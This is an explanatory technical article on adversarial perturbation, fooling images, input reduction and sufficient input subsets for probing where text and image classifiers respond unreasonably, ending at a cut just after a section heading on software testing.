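# Finding inputs on which models behave unreasonably: input reduction and adversarial perturbation

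## Two ways a model can respond unreasonably to an input

Input reduction and adversarial perturbation are two families of methods for finding inputs on which a trained machine-learning model behaves unreasonably. A model may score well on its test set, the examples held back to grade it, and still respond absurdly to inputs found by deliberate search. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that changes the model's answer but not the correct answer. Input reduction deletes parts of an input step by step for as long as the model's answer stays the same, often leaving a fragment from which no person could answer. Researchers developed both on classifiers, so the vocabulary comes from classification.

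### What goes in and what comes out

A classifier takes an input, represented as a list of numbers, and returns one answer from a fixed set. A greyscale picture of a handwritten digit, 28 pixels by 28, is a list of 784 brightness values. For a sentence, the program looks up a vector for each word, called the word's embedding, whose values come from training. The output is also a list of numbers, one for each possible answer. These numbers are nonnegative and sum to 1, so they can serve as probabilities. The model's answer is the one with the largest probability, and that probability is the model's confidence. For example, a digit classifier that returns 0.97 for "3" has answered "3" with confidence 0.97.

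Calling a classifier's probabilities "confidence" overstates what they measure. They sum to 1 whatever the input, so a digit classifier returns a digit even for a photograph of a shoe. Ideally, it would assign about 0.1 to each digit in that case, but ordinary training doesn't optimize for this, since every training image shows a digit.

Many of the searches also use a gradient, which is a list of derivatives, one for each number in the input, such as the brightness of a pixel. Each derivative is the change in confidence divided by a very small change in that number, so a large positive derivative means that raising the number slightly would raise the confidence a lot. Training uses gradients to adjust the model, whereas a person looking for failures keeps the model fixed and adjusts the input. The gradient is only reliable close to the input where it is computed. Words can't be changed in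 tiny steps, so for text the gradient can at best suggest which word to change or drop.

### The tasks

Most of the experiments use a few public datasets. For reading comprehension, *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) provides 107,785 questions that crowd workers wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. The model has to pick out the answer to each question as a span, a run of words in the paragraph. For textual entailment, *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, a dataset of 570,152 sentence pairs, each made up of a premise and a hypothesis. The model has to classify each pair by whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). Visual question answering pairs a picture with a question in ordinary words, such as how many slices of pizza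 are on the table, and its standard dataset comes from *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015).

In image classification, the model names what a picture shows. *The CIFAR-10 dataset* (Krizhevsky) provides 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a yearly contest on the far larger ImageNet, covering hundreds of categories and millions of images. Researchers often try an idea first on MNIST, a small and easy collection of handwritten digits.

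### Oversensitivity and undersensitivity

Take an input, change it, and ask two things. Did the right answer change? Did the model's answer change?

| | The model's answer stays the same | The model's answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| **The right answer stays the same** | Reasonable | Oversensitivity |
| **The right answer changes** | Undersensitivity | Reasonable, if the new answer is the right one |

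Oversensitivity is the better known of the two failures. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took photographs that AlexNet, a prominent image classifier at the time, had labelled correctly, and altered them so slightly that a person can hardly see the difference. AlexNet labelled every altered picture in their figure "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065 on a scale where a pixel runs from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. The effect depends on how the pixels are changed as well as by how much. On MNIST, tailored changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely legible but left about half of them correctly classified.

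Undersensitivity is also called overstability, excessive invariance and obstinacy. The standard example comes from Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), whose *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* introduced input reduction. In a SQuAD paragraph, John Jacob Astor IV invested $100,000 in 1899 so that Nikola Tesla could develop a new lighting system, and Tesla spent the money on his experiments in Colorado Springs. Asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the model correctly picked "Colorado Springs experiments" with confidence 0.78. Feng and colleagues then left the paragraph unchanged and deleted words from the question until only "did" remained. The model still picked "Colorado Springs experiments", and its confidence rose to 0.91. The paragraph still contained the answer, but it also contained a date, a sum of money and an investor's name, and a reader given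 only "did" couldn't tell which of these to look for.

The table classifies pairs of inputs, so the same input can be an oversensitivity or an undersensitivity failure depending on what it is compared with. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) make this point about images in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. If changes can be any size, a misclassified image is an oversensitivity failure relative to an image with the same right answer, and an undersensitivity failure relative to one that shares only the model's answer. This explains a confusing case in research on text. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added a misleading sentence to SQuAD paragraphs. Asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, one model correctly answered John Elway, but switched to Jeff Dean after the paragraph gained a sentence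 about Dean's jersey number in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". By the table this is oversensitivity, because the model's answer changed when the right answer didn't. Jia and Liang call it overstability, which is also correct, because the model fails to distinguish the sentence that answers the question from one that merely shares words with it.

### Two searches and the judge they need

Here x is the original input, x′ is the changed input, f(x) is the model's answer to x, and O(x) is the right answer, as given by an imaginary oracle that is always correct. A search for oversensitivity looks for an x′ where f(x′) ≠ f(x) but O(x′) = O(x), and a search for undersensitivity looks for one where f(x′) = f(x) but O(x′) ≠ O(x).

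Each search optimises a quantity subject to a constraint. Szegedy and colleagues look for the smallest change r such that f(x + r) = l, where l is a wrong label chosen in advance and x + r must remain a valid image. Another common approach is to fix a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed, and maximise the model's error within it. Feng and colleagues in effect minimise the number of words left in x′ while keeping f(x′) = f(x). Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, keep the question at full length but replace words in it with others that ought to change its answer. They look for the replacements that most increase the probability of the original answer, and count an attack as successful only if that probability is higher than for the original question.

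None of these working versions uses O. They substitute a small distance for "the right answer is the same", and a very short text or a swapped name for "the right answer is different". Some substitute is necessary, because a program that computed O would already perform the task perfectly and nobody would need the model. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) proves that a faithful measure of distance would be just as hard to find as such a program. Suppose we had a distance under which every input is closer to all inputs with the same right answer than to any input with a different one. We could then build a perfect classifier by keeping one labelled example of each class and giving each new input the label of the nearest example.

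So the substitutes fail in both directions. Tramèr and colleagues turned an MNIST "3" into a "5" by changing only 20 pixels. A search that treated every change of that size as harmless would have counted the answer "5" as an error. In text, even a one-word edit can change the meaning. Jia and Liang observe that most edits to a sentence change its meaning, so a search cannot treat small edits as safe.

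A partial remedy is to edit inputs using rules that predictably preserve or change their meaning. Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, tested dialogue systems with "Should-Not-Change" edits, such as replacing "She bought a bike" with "She purchased a bicycle", and with "Should-Change" edits, such as adding a negation to "I want some coffee". These rules can still fail because, as Niu and Bansal point out, whether a paraphrase is faithful depends on the context, particularly for words with several meanings.

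The other remedy is to ask people, but this is slow and costs money, and people disagree even about ordinary inputs that nobody has altered. Bowman and colleagues had five annotators label about a tenth of their sentence pairs, and all five agreed on only 58% of them. In about 2% of cases, no label got three votes. Agrawal and colleagues collected ten answers to every question about a picture and give a model full marks if at least three people gave the same answer as the model, so "yes" and "no" can both get full marks on the same question.

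Reduced inputs raise a difficulty of their own, since it is not obvious that a question consisting of "did" has a right answer at all. Tramèr and colleagues let their oracle return a "garbage class" for inputs that nobody could label, but their definition of undersensitivity requires the changed input to belong to some other real class. The Tesla example would fail that requirement. Welbl and colleagues have a similar doubt about deletion: it is unclear, they write, what behaviour one should expect from a model on unnatural text. The doubt is fair, though I would not say it disposes of the example, because

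 the confidence is open to criticism even where the answer is not. Every question in the original SQuAD has an answer in its paragraph, so a model trained on it has no way to decline and must return some span. It could still return one with low confidence. What needs explaining in the Tesla case is the 0.91.

### Inputs built from nothing

Some failures don't start from an original input. A rubbish example is an input that a person would assign to none of the classes but that the model classifies with high confidence. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that these are easy to make. They fed 10,000 samples of random noise to classifiers trained on MNIST and counted an error whenever any digit received a probability above 0.5. One neural network erred on 98.35% of the samples, with an average confidence of 92.8% on its mistakes.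 A network trained on CIFAR-10 erred on 93.4% of 1,000 noise images. The problem is not limited to deep networks, since a simple linear classifier erred on 59.8% of the MNIST noise. A network of a different design, whose units respond only near particular points in the input space, made no errors.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used a more elaborate method and called the results fooling images. Their program stores, for every class, the image that has so far received the highest confidence for that class. At each step it picks a stored image, alters it at random, and runs the classifier on the result. If the new image receives higher confidence for any class than the image stored for that class, it replaces that image. Starting from noise, the method produced unrecognisable images for every MNIST digit, at 99.99% confidence, in fewer than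 50 generations. The method was less successful on ImageNet. After 20,000 generations of altering individual pixels, the median confidence over the 1,000 classes was only 21.59%, although 45 classes had an image at 99% or more. When the program evolved regular patterns instead of individual pixels, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations.

Goodfellow and colleagues thought evolving images was unnecessary, except perhaps on ImageNet, and the pixel-noise results there suggest they were right to make that exception. One can also debate how meaningless the patterned images are. The "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" has orange against blue. Nguyen and colleagues hold that nobody would name the object without a hint, but grant that people who know the label can often see where it came from. An evolved image needs only the features that distinguish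 its class from the others.

When there is no original input, there is no change, so the two-by-two table does not apply. Input reduction does start from a real question and deletes words from it, but Feng and colleagues argue that the reduced questions still meet the definition of rubbish examples, because people struggle to answer from them while the model stays confident.

### From 2013 to 2020

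The work on images came first. Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in 2013, and in December 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues published a much faster way to make them, the same month that Nguyen and colleagues published their evolved images. In 2017 Jia and Liang contrasted the two failures, describing image classifiers as oversensitive and reading systems as overstable. Input reduction followed in 2018, when Feng and colleagues wanted to know whether the words that explanation methods highlight account for a model's prediction. Niu and Bansal tested dialogue systems for both failures that same year, and Jacobsen and colleagues defined both for image classifiers in terms of a single oracle. By 2020 Welbl and colleagues had designed an attack that targets undersensitivity, and Tramèr and colleagues had found that reducing one failure can worsen the other, since digit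 classifiers made more robust to small perturbations became more likely to keep their answer when the digit had actually changed. Research on oversensitivity continues, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) starts from the phenomenon that Szegedy and colleagues described in 2013.

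## Shrinking a text until almost nothing is left

Input reduction grew out of research on explaining predictions. A common explanation of a classifier's answer is a heatmap, which colours each word of the input by how much the answer depends on it. If the heatmap is right, deleting the least important words one at a time should leave the words that matter most. Feng and colleagues tried this and often ended up with remnants like "did", which was all that remained of the question about Tesla's spending.

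### Scoring the words

The method needs a score for each word. Let f(y | x) be the probability that the model assigns to answer y on input x, where y is the answer it gives to the complete input. The importance score of word i is the fall in that probability when the word goes:

g(xᵢ | x) = f(y | x) − f(y | x₋ᵢ)

Here x₋ᵢ is the text without word i. If the model is 0.80 confident in its answer on the full text and 0.65 confident in the same answer when "money" is removed, then "money" scores 0.15. A word has a negative score if removing it raises the confidence.

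Computing these scores exactly is slow. Each score needs a forward pass, which is one run of the model from input to output, so a text of n words needs n passes on top of the one for the original. The scores change after every deletion, so the program has to recompute them. Shrinking a 300-word review to one word this way takes 45,149 passes.

The gradient gives a cheaper estimate. The model receives word i as an embedding eᵢ, and deleting the word is roughly like replacing that embedding with zeros. If the confidence changed in a straight line as eᵢ shrank to zero, the total fall would be the dot product of the embedding and the gradient:

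g(xᵢ | x) ≈ eᵢ · ∂f(y | x)/∂eᵢ

A dot product multiplies two lists number by number and adds up the results. For an embedding of (2, −1) and a gradient of (0.1, 0.3), the dot product is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so deleting the word should raise the confidence by about 0.1. A single backward pass, the computation that training uses to obtain gradients, gives the gradients for all the words, so one forward and one backward pass are enough to score every word in a text of any length.

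The estimate may be inaccurate because the method is only reliable for small changes, and going to zero is a large one. Actually deleting a word also moves every later word one place to the left. Feng and colleagues nevertheless report that the method selected the same words for removal as exhaustive scoring, and they used it in all their experiments.

### The deletion loop

With the scores in hand, the basic procedure is short:

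1. Run the model on the full input and record its answer.
2. Score every word that the search may delete.
3. Delete the word with the lowest score and run the model on what remains.
4. If the answer is the same, return to step 2 with the shorter text. If it has changed, put the last word back and stop.

On SQuAD, an answer counts as "the same" only if it is exactly the same span of the paragraph. The loop compares each answer with the model's original answer and doesn't use the correct one, so it also works on unlabelled text. The model's accuracy on reduced inputs equals its accuracy on the originals by construction, so this equality isn't evidence of anything.

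To get the shortest inputs they could, Feng and colleagues added beam search, which follows several partly reduced versions at once. From each version, the search may delete any of the k lowest-scoring words, instead of only the lowest. Every version must still produce the original answer. For a text of L words, the width k is max(1, min(5, L − 3)), so it is five for texts of eight words or more and falls to one at four words or fewer, where the search is greedy again. They capped k at five because wider beams gave comparable results.

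### The Super Bowl question

One SQuAD paragraph says that before the Super Bowl, the Panthers used the San Jose State practice facility and the Broncos practised at Stanford University. The question asks about the Broncos, and the model correctly answers "Stanford University". The model predicts the first and last words of the answer span separately and picks the span with the highest product of the two probabilities. Feng and colleagues therefore print two confidences for each step, and the last column here shows their product.

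| Question | Next word to go | Start, end | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | Broncos | 0.90, 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | the (first) | 0.92, 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | for | 0.91, 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | Bowl | 0.92, 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Where did practice the Super? | the | 0.94, 0.90 | 0.85 |
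| Where did practice Super? | Where | 0.93, 0.90 | 0.84 |
| did practice Super? | | 0.40, 0.50 | 0.20 |

The first deletion removes "Broncos", the only word that identifies the team. Without it, the question could be about either team, and a sensible model would divide its probability between San Jose State and Stanford. This model became very slightly more confident in Stanford, and it had scored "Broncos" as the least important word in the question. Later deletions make the question look sillier but no more ambiguous about which team is meant.

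In the last row, deleting "Where" cut the probability of the span from 0.84 to 0.20, although Feng and colleagues describe the confidence as high throughout. The model kept its answer only because no other span had a higher probability. A drop that large is odd for a word that the search had selected as expendable. Either the gradient estimate was poor at that point, or every remaining word mattered.

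### How short the inputs become

Feng and colleagues ran the search on the validation sets of SQuAD, SNLI and VQA, the visual question answering dataset. They used one model per dataset, and all three processed text with recurrent networks, which take in a sentence one word at a time.

| Dataset | Part reduced | Average length after reduction | Confidence after reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Question | 2.27 words | Slightly lower |
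| SNLI | Hypothesis | 1.50 words | Slightly lower |
| VQA | Question | 2.30 words | Higher |

In all three tasks, the search could often reduce the text to a single word. Feng and colleagues write in their conclusion that this happens "without lowering model confidence", which is slightly stronger than the results support. The change in confidence varies a good deal between examples. For the premise "Well dressed man and woman dancing in the street" and the hypothesis "Two man is dancing on the street", the model answered contradiction with confidence 0.977. When the hypothesis was reduced to "dancing", it gave the same answer with confidence 0.706. In a VQA example, "What color is the flower?" was reduced to "flower?" and the answer stayed "yellow". The paper prints this example twice with different numbers, and the confidence falls from 0.827 to 0.819 in one place but rises from 0.847 to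 0.918 in the other. Individual confidences are therefore weaker evidence than the distributions over whole datasets.

A model's answer on a very short remnant is sometimes reasonable. In another SNLI example, the premise describes a man with his mouth open who is adjusting dials. The hypothesis, "a man is sleeping", shrank to "sleeping", which most people would still accept as a contradiction. "Dancing" is plainly absurd as a contradiction, since its premise says that people are dancing. *Revisiting Pathologies of Neural Models under Input Reduction* (Kruengkrai and Yamagishi, 2023) found that even reduced inputs that people cannot understand may contain valid statistical patterns from the dataset. The lengths of the remnants show how little text the model needs to keep its answer, but not whether it should have kept it. Feng and colleagues tested that by giving the remnants to people, who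 did much worse on most of them than on the originals.

They chose tasks with paired inputs partly because the absurdity is easy to see there, since one word is not enough to ask a proper question about a paragraph. They report similar results on two tasks with a single input, sentiment analysis and the trivia game Quizbowl.

### Why the heatmap moves

Each step deletes the word that is least important at that point. The heatmap changes as words are removed, so the words it first marked as most important often don't survive to the end. Feng and colleagues show this with the question "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" Once "contest" is gone, "advertisement" is the most important word and "QuickBooks" the least. Deleting "QuickBooks" makes "advertisement" the least important word, so the next step removes it.

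They call this second-order sensitivity. First-order sensitivity is how much the confidence changes when the input changes slightly, and it is what a heatmap displays. Second-order sensitivity is how much the heatmap itself changes. Writing out the definition of the importance score shows why one can be small while the other is large. When word i goes, the score of another word j falls by

g(xⱼ | x) − g(xⱼ | x₋ᵢ) = f(y | x) − f(y | x₋ᵢ) − f(y | x₋ⱼ) + f(y | x₋ᵢ,₋ⱼ)

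The last term is the confidence with both words missing, which can't be measured by deleting a single word from the original text. Suppose a model's confidence is 0.9 when the text contains at least one of two words and 0.3 when it contains neither. Each word has an importance score of zero, because deleting it alone leaves the confidence at 0.9. Once one is deleted, the other's score rises to 0.6. A heatmap of the original text would leave both words blank, even though the model's high confidence depends on having at least one of them.

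If the confidence were a plain sum of one contribution per word, the right-hand side would always be zero and the heatmap would never move. Feng and colleagues point out that reading a heatmap as if this were so, as people tend to do, is correct only for models that take a weighted sum of the words, and most neural networks combine words in more complicated ways. Earlier researchers had shifted the heatmaps of image classifiers by searching for changes that would shift them. Here the heatmap shifts when a program deletes the word that supposedly matters least.

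In the Super Bowl example, the heatmap was accurate. It would have left "Broncos" pale, and an alert reader would have noticed that something was wrong with the model. But when a model behaves unreasonably only after several deletions, as in the other example, a heatmap of the original text cannot reveal the problem. Input reduction can, because it recomputes the scores at every step.

### Choices to make before running it

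Feng and colleagues reduced only the question or hypothesis and left the paragraph, premise or picture intact. On SQuAD, this keeps the answer available in the paragraph, so the search tests whether the model's answer depends on what the question asks. Deleting words from the paragraph would instead test how much evidence the answer requires. AllenNLP, a software library for language models, lets the user choose which input field to reduce.

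If input reduction only has to preserve the model's answer, the confidence can fall a long way. On SNLI, which has three possible answers, the top answer can have a probability barely above one third, and on SQuAD, which has many possible spans, it can be far lower. The alternative is to stop when the next step would take the confidence below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, the Super Bowl reduction would have ended one step earlier, at "Where did practice Super?" That question is one word longer than the final one, but it is stronger evidence against the model because the confidence is as high as it was at the start.

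A wider beam requires more model runs but can find shorter remnants. Feng and colleagues used a beam width of five, and the AllenNLP version defaults to three. A user who only wants to check whether a model has the problem can start with the greedy loop, which removed "Broncos" from the Super Bowl question at its first step.

Some tasks make no sense unless certain words stay in the input. *Adapt or Get Left Behind* (Rietzler, Stabinger and colleagues, 2019) applied input reduction to classifiers built on BERT, a language model from Google. The classifiers predict the sentiment towards one named thing in a review, so the reduction never deletes the name of that thing. In the review "The sauce is excellent (very fresh) with dabs of real mozzarella", the target is the mozzarella. The reference label is neutral, but all three models predicted "positive", and for all three the reduction left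 "excellent" beside the protected phrase. The models had applied the praise for the sauce to the mozzarella.

In that case the remnant makes sense and explains the error, and Rietzler and colleagues say the same of most of the examples they discuss. They picked those examples for a case study, so the examples don't show how often reduction gives sensible results on BERT. The task also matters, because a single adjective can be enough to identify a sentiment but hardly ever the football team a question is about. *AllenNLP Interpret* (Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues, 2019) gives similar examples from a model that labels names in a sentence. The word "named" was enough for the model to label a person, and "in downtown" was enough for a location. These are reasonable clues, but a model that relied only on them would be easy to mislead.

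### A ready-made version

TextAttack, an open-source Python library of attacks on language models, includes a recipe for input reduction. In the library's command-line format, the following line runs it on 100 examples, using a BERT classifier trained to judge the sentiment of film reviews:

`textattack attack --recipe input-reduction --model bert-base-uncased-mr --num-examples 100`

The recipe gives each shortened text a score. If the model no longer returns the correct label, the score is 0. Otherwise, for a text that started with n₀ words and has n left, the TextAttack score is

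(n₀ − n)/n₀ + p/n₀

with a ceiling of 1, where p is the probability of the label. Since p cannot exceed 1, confidence can never outweigh a whole word and serves only to choose between texts of equal length. Take an original of ten words. Four remaining words at confidence 0.5 score 0.65, while five words at 0.9 score 0.59.

Despite its name, TextAttack's recipe differs from the method of Feng and colleagues in ways that change the results. It skips any input that the model initially gets wrong, so it needs labelled data, and it doesn't use beam search. More seriously, it ranks the words once, by the effect of deleting each one from the original text, and then tries deleting them in that order without ranking them again. It therefore relies on the first heatmap throughout, which the QuickBooks example shows is risky. The recipe does need far fewer runs of the model, around 600 for a 300-word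 review instead of 45,149.

The recipe also never removes stopwords, which are very common words such as "the" and "did". A typical stopword list includes five of the nine words in the Super Bowl question, so the search could never shrink it below "Where did the for the". The question about Tesla could not shrink to "did" either, because "what" and "on" would also stay. Anyone who wants to reproduce the published examples should remove this constraint.

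Changing the ranking method to save time is risky. TextAttack's search routine can also rank words by gradient, but it puts the words with the largest gradients first. This order suits attacks meant to change the model's answer, but it would make input reduction start by deleting the words that matter most.

### Arithmetic problems

Newcomb and Kalita (2022), in *Explaining Math Word Problem Solvers*, applied the method to a model that reads a school arithmetic problem and writes an equation for it. They trained a recurrent network on MaWPS, a collection of 2,373 problems, with the numbers replaced by placeholders. They then deleted words from each problem until the equation gave a wrong answer, excluding problems the model already got wrong. By that point they had deleted 62.3% of the words on average, with a median of 68.1%. For one problem, the model still produced the right equation with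 99% confidence when the text had been reduced to "his number0 each his number1 many".

In the paper's worked example, Emily collects some cards, her father gives her more, Bruce has some apples, and the question is how many cards Emily has. The program deletes every occurrence of a word at once, so all four remaining mentions of Emily go in a single step. After thirteen steps, the text reads "number0 . number1 . Bruce number2 apples ." The cards, the father and the question are gone, but the model still produces the correct equation, with confidence 0.995. When the program then deletes "Bruce", the equation comes out wrong, even though his apples have nothing to do with the problem.

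Input reduction does not show that the model ignores most words in general, because the search picks the words whose loss does the least harm in each problem. When Newcomb and Kalita instead deleted all nouns and verbs from every problem, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 55.3%, and with only the number placeholders left it was 12.2%. As they argue, even 55.3% is hard to reconcile with a model that follows the events in a story, but blanket deletion hurts accuracy far more than selective deletion.

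Newcomb and Kalita also warn that their model is highly confident about nearly everything, including its wrong equations, and that this makes the reduction results less credible. In the Emily example, for example, the confidence stayed between 0.999993 and 0.999999 over the first eleven deletions, so differences in the sixth decimal place determined which word was removed next. The order of deletion means very little in such a case. The finding that the equation survives still holds, because it does not depend on the order.

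### Newer uses

All three models that Feng and colleagues tested predate the transformer classifiers that soon replaced them, but transformers also have the general problem. *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* (2021) altered sentences in ways that destroyed their meaning and found that large transformer models could still classify them, while people did little better than chance.

Researchers have recently applied input reduction's importance score to images. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each one as a token, as a language model does with a word or part of a word. It accepts any number of tokens, so a program can remove a patch instead of painting it grey. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) removes single patches, measures the change in confidence, and compares the influential patches with a box drawn around the object. A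 classifier that depends on patches outside the box may be recognising the background. Unlike input reduction, the method restores each patch before removing the next, so two patches that can stand in for each other may both appear unimportant.

Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, used the same loop to shorten the reasoning that a large language model writes on the way to an answer. At each step, their program tries every possible deletion and removes the token whose deletion leaves the highest likelihood. It stops at a length fixed in advance instead of when the answer changes. They rescore the tokens at each step because the importance of one token depends on which others remain.

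The text that survives in their experiments looks much more sensible than "did". On grade-school arithmetic, the search tended to keep equations and symbols and to discard pronouns early. Weaker models trained on the shortened reasoning also did better than those trained on text that four other methods had cut to the same length. One likely reason is that their main version keeps the joint probability of the answer and the remaining text high, which penalizes deletions that leave gibberish. When they preserved only the answer, as Feng and colleagues do, the difference between the kinds of token was less marked.

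### What the search can miss

Greedy deletion can stop before it finds the shortest input that preserves the prediction. Suppose a review has been reduced to "not bad fun", which a sentiment classifier labels positive, and "fun" has the lowest score. The search deletes "fun" and then has to stop at "not bad", because "not" and "bad" would each be labeled negative, even though "fun" alone would have been labeled positive. A beam search may help, since it could also try deleting "not" first, but only if "bad fun" is still labeled positive. If "bad fun" and "not fun" are both labeled negative, no search that deletes one word at a time and requires the same prediction at every step can get from "not bad fun" to "fun".

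Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, note that finding the smallest set of words that yields the same prediction is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the length of the text. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves a closely related result for neural network classifiers. Vafa and colleagues also search greedily, but they start with no words and add the most helpful one at each step, which takes far fewer steps when a few words from a long text are enough.

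For short inputs this difficulty is mostly theoretical. The Super Bowl question has ten tokens, counting the question mark, so a program can try all 1,024 subsets and find the true minimum. A 300-word review has too many subsets to try (the number has 91 digits), and a greedy or beam search can find a short remnant but can't guarantee that it is the shortest. The average lengths that Feng and colleagues report are therefore upper limits on how short the inputs could get. This supports their argument, since a better search could only have found shorter ones.

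Feng and colleagues found that beam search often returns several remnants of the same minimum length for one input. They kept all of them when they retrained the models to be less certain on reduced inputs, but a published example usually shows only one. If "did" and "money" both preserve the answer to the Tesla question, an example that shows only "did" makes the model look absurd, when "money" would have made it look merely hasty. Anyone reporting a reduced input should print every remnant of that length, or at least pick one by a rule fixed beforehand.

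## Finding the smallest part of an input that is enough

Input reduction counts part of an input as enough if the model still gives the same answer, however far its confidence falls. Other methods define "enough" more strictly, and some give guarantees about how small the result is.

### Sufficient input subsets

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, fix a confidence threshold τ in advance. Let S be a set of features, such as words or pixels, and let x_S be the input with only those features visible and everything else masked, meaning replaced by a value that is supposed to carry no information. If f_c is the probability the model gives to class c, then S is sufficient when

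f_c(x_S) ≥ τ

A sufficient input subset is a set of features that meets this condition and contains no smaller set that does. Carter and colleagues mask features instead of deleting them, because removing a pixel would disturb the rest of the picture. They replace each masked feature with its average value over the dataset. They advise against masking with zeros, which changed the predictions more than the average did and so seemed to carry information.

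The search is called backward selection, and it runs past the point where input reduction would stop:

1. Try masking each visible feature in turn, and keep the mask on the one whose loss leaves the confidence highest.
2. Repeat until everything is masked, recording the order.
3. Restore the features in reverse order, beginning with the last one masked, until the confidence reaches τ.

Backward selection continues until no words are left to remove, because the confidence can fall below the threshold τ and then rise above it again. Suppose τ is 0.90 and a five-word text gives confidences of 0.97, 0.95, 0.86, 0.92 and 0.50 as the number of visible words falls from five to one. A search that stops when the confidence first falls below τ returns four words, while backward selection returns two.

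The result has the modest guarantee that masking any one more feature would take the confidence below τ. When the search reached this set while masking features, it tried masking each remaining one and chose the one that left the confidence highest. Even that choice took the confidence below τ, since otherwise step 3 would have stopped earlier, so every other choice did too.

One input can contain several sufficient subsets. To find more, the program masks the subset it has found and searches the remaining features, repeating this until they can't reach τ. With the review "not bad fun", backward selection may first return "not bad" and then find "fun" in the next round. In one beer review, Carter and colleagues found three separate subsets, each of which was enough for a positive prediction about the aroma. The method returns nothing if the fully masked input already reaches τ, because no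 particular feature is responsible for the decision.

Many of these subsets make sense. For example, "grapefruit mango pineapple" and "smell amazing wonderful" were each enough for a positive aroma prediction. The subsets can also reveal differences between models of similar accuracy. On handwritten 4s, a convolutional network, which builds up its answer from small patches of the image, needed a few connected strokes, while a plainer network relied on pixels scattered over the whole digit. A subset that was enough for one network was usually not enough for the other.

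### Scaling up to photographs

Backward selection on an input with p features needs about p²/2 runs of the model. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so it needs roughly half a million runs, which take about a minute or less. A 299 by 299 ImageNet image has 89,401 pixels and would need about four billion runs.

*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) introduced Batched Gradient SIS to avoid this. The program represents the mask as a list M with one number per pixel, 0 for visible and 1 for masked. It computes the gradient of the confidence with respect to M, so one backward pass estimates the effect of masking each pixel. It then masks the k pixels whose removal should lower the confidence least, and repeats with a new gradient. For an image of p pixels, this takes about p/k gradient evaluations. With k = 100, an ImageNet picture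 needs about 900, and ten graphics cards processed 32 pictures in one to two minutes.

The gradient is as unreliable here as it is for deleting words. A bad estimate can make the final subset larger than necessary, but it can't make the program return an insufficient subset, because the program runs the model on the subset first. The guarantee about single features no longer holds, because the program adds and removes pixels in blocks of 100.

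### How little of a picture is enough

Carter and colleagues used the original search on CIFAR-10 with a threshold of 0.99. The subsets it found covered less than 5% of the image on average for each of the three networks they tested.

| Network | Images with confidence of at least 99% | Mean subset size | The same images after calibration | Mean size after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 7,829 | 2.36% | 5,805 | 2.94% |
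| ResNet18 | 8,596 | 2.53% | 5,934 | 3.54% |
| VGG16 | 9,048 | 2.18% | 23 | 8.26% |

For ResNet20, 2.36% is about 24 pixels. Neural networks can be overconfident, which would make the 0.99 threshold easy to reach, so the last two columns show results after calibration. Calibration rescales a model's confidence so that, for example, answers given at 90% are right about 90% of the time. The subsets grew but stayed below 4% for the two ResNets, which suggests that overconfidence is not the only reason they are small. The VGG16 figure is weak evidence because it is based on only 23 images.

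Accuracy depends heavily on which pixels remain. When Carter and colleagues kept a random 5% of each image, the networks' accuracy fell to about 10%, the chance level for ten classes. The useful pixels also differ between models. One ResNet18 classified its own 5% subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, which differed only in its random starting values, was only 25.8% accurate on them. People classify such subsets poorly, although new networks can learn to classify them.

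On ImageNet, with the threshold at 0.90, Inception v3 needed a mean of 9.14% of the image, or about 8,200 pixels. Class averages ranged from 1.1% for bearskins, the tall fur caps of ceremonial guards, to 40.0% for English foxhounds. Many subsets lay outside the object. In a picture of a pizza, the pixels followed the plate and the table behind it. For a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light and a street sign they were sky. Over a sample of 1,000 pictures, the chosen pixels clustered along the borders.

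Carter and colleagues conclude that the model relies heavily on backgrounds. The border pattern is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the search method affects where the pixels lie. On CIFAR-10, Batched Gradient SIS found subsets that were more concentrated at the edges than those from the original search. The original search had found subsets along the bottom border for ResNet20, but this was because of how the program broke ties, and random tie-breaking moved them towards the centre. A background subset shows that the background is enough for a confident answer, but a single subset per picture doesn't rule out that the object is enough too.

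### The same task in software testing

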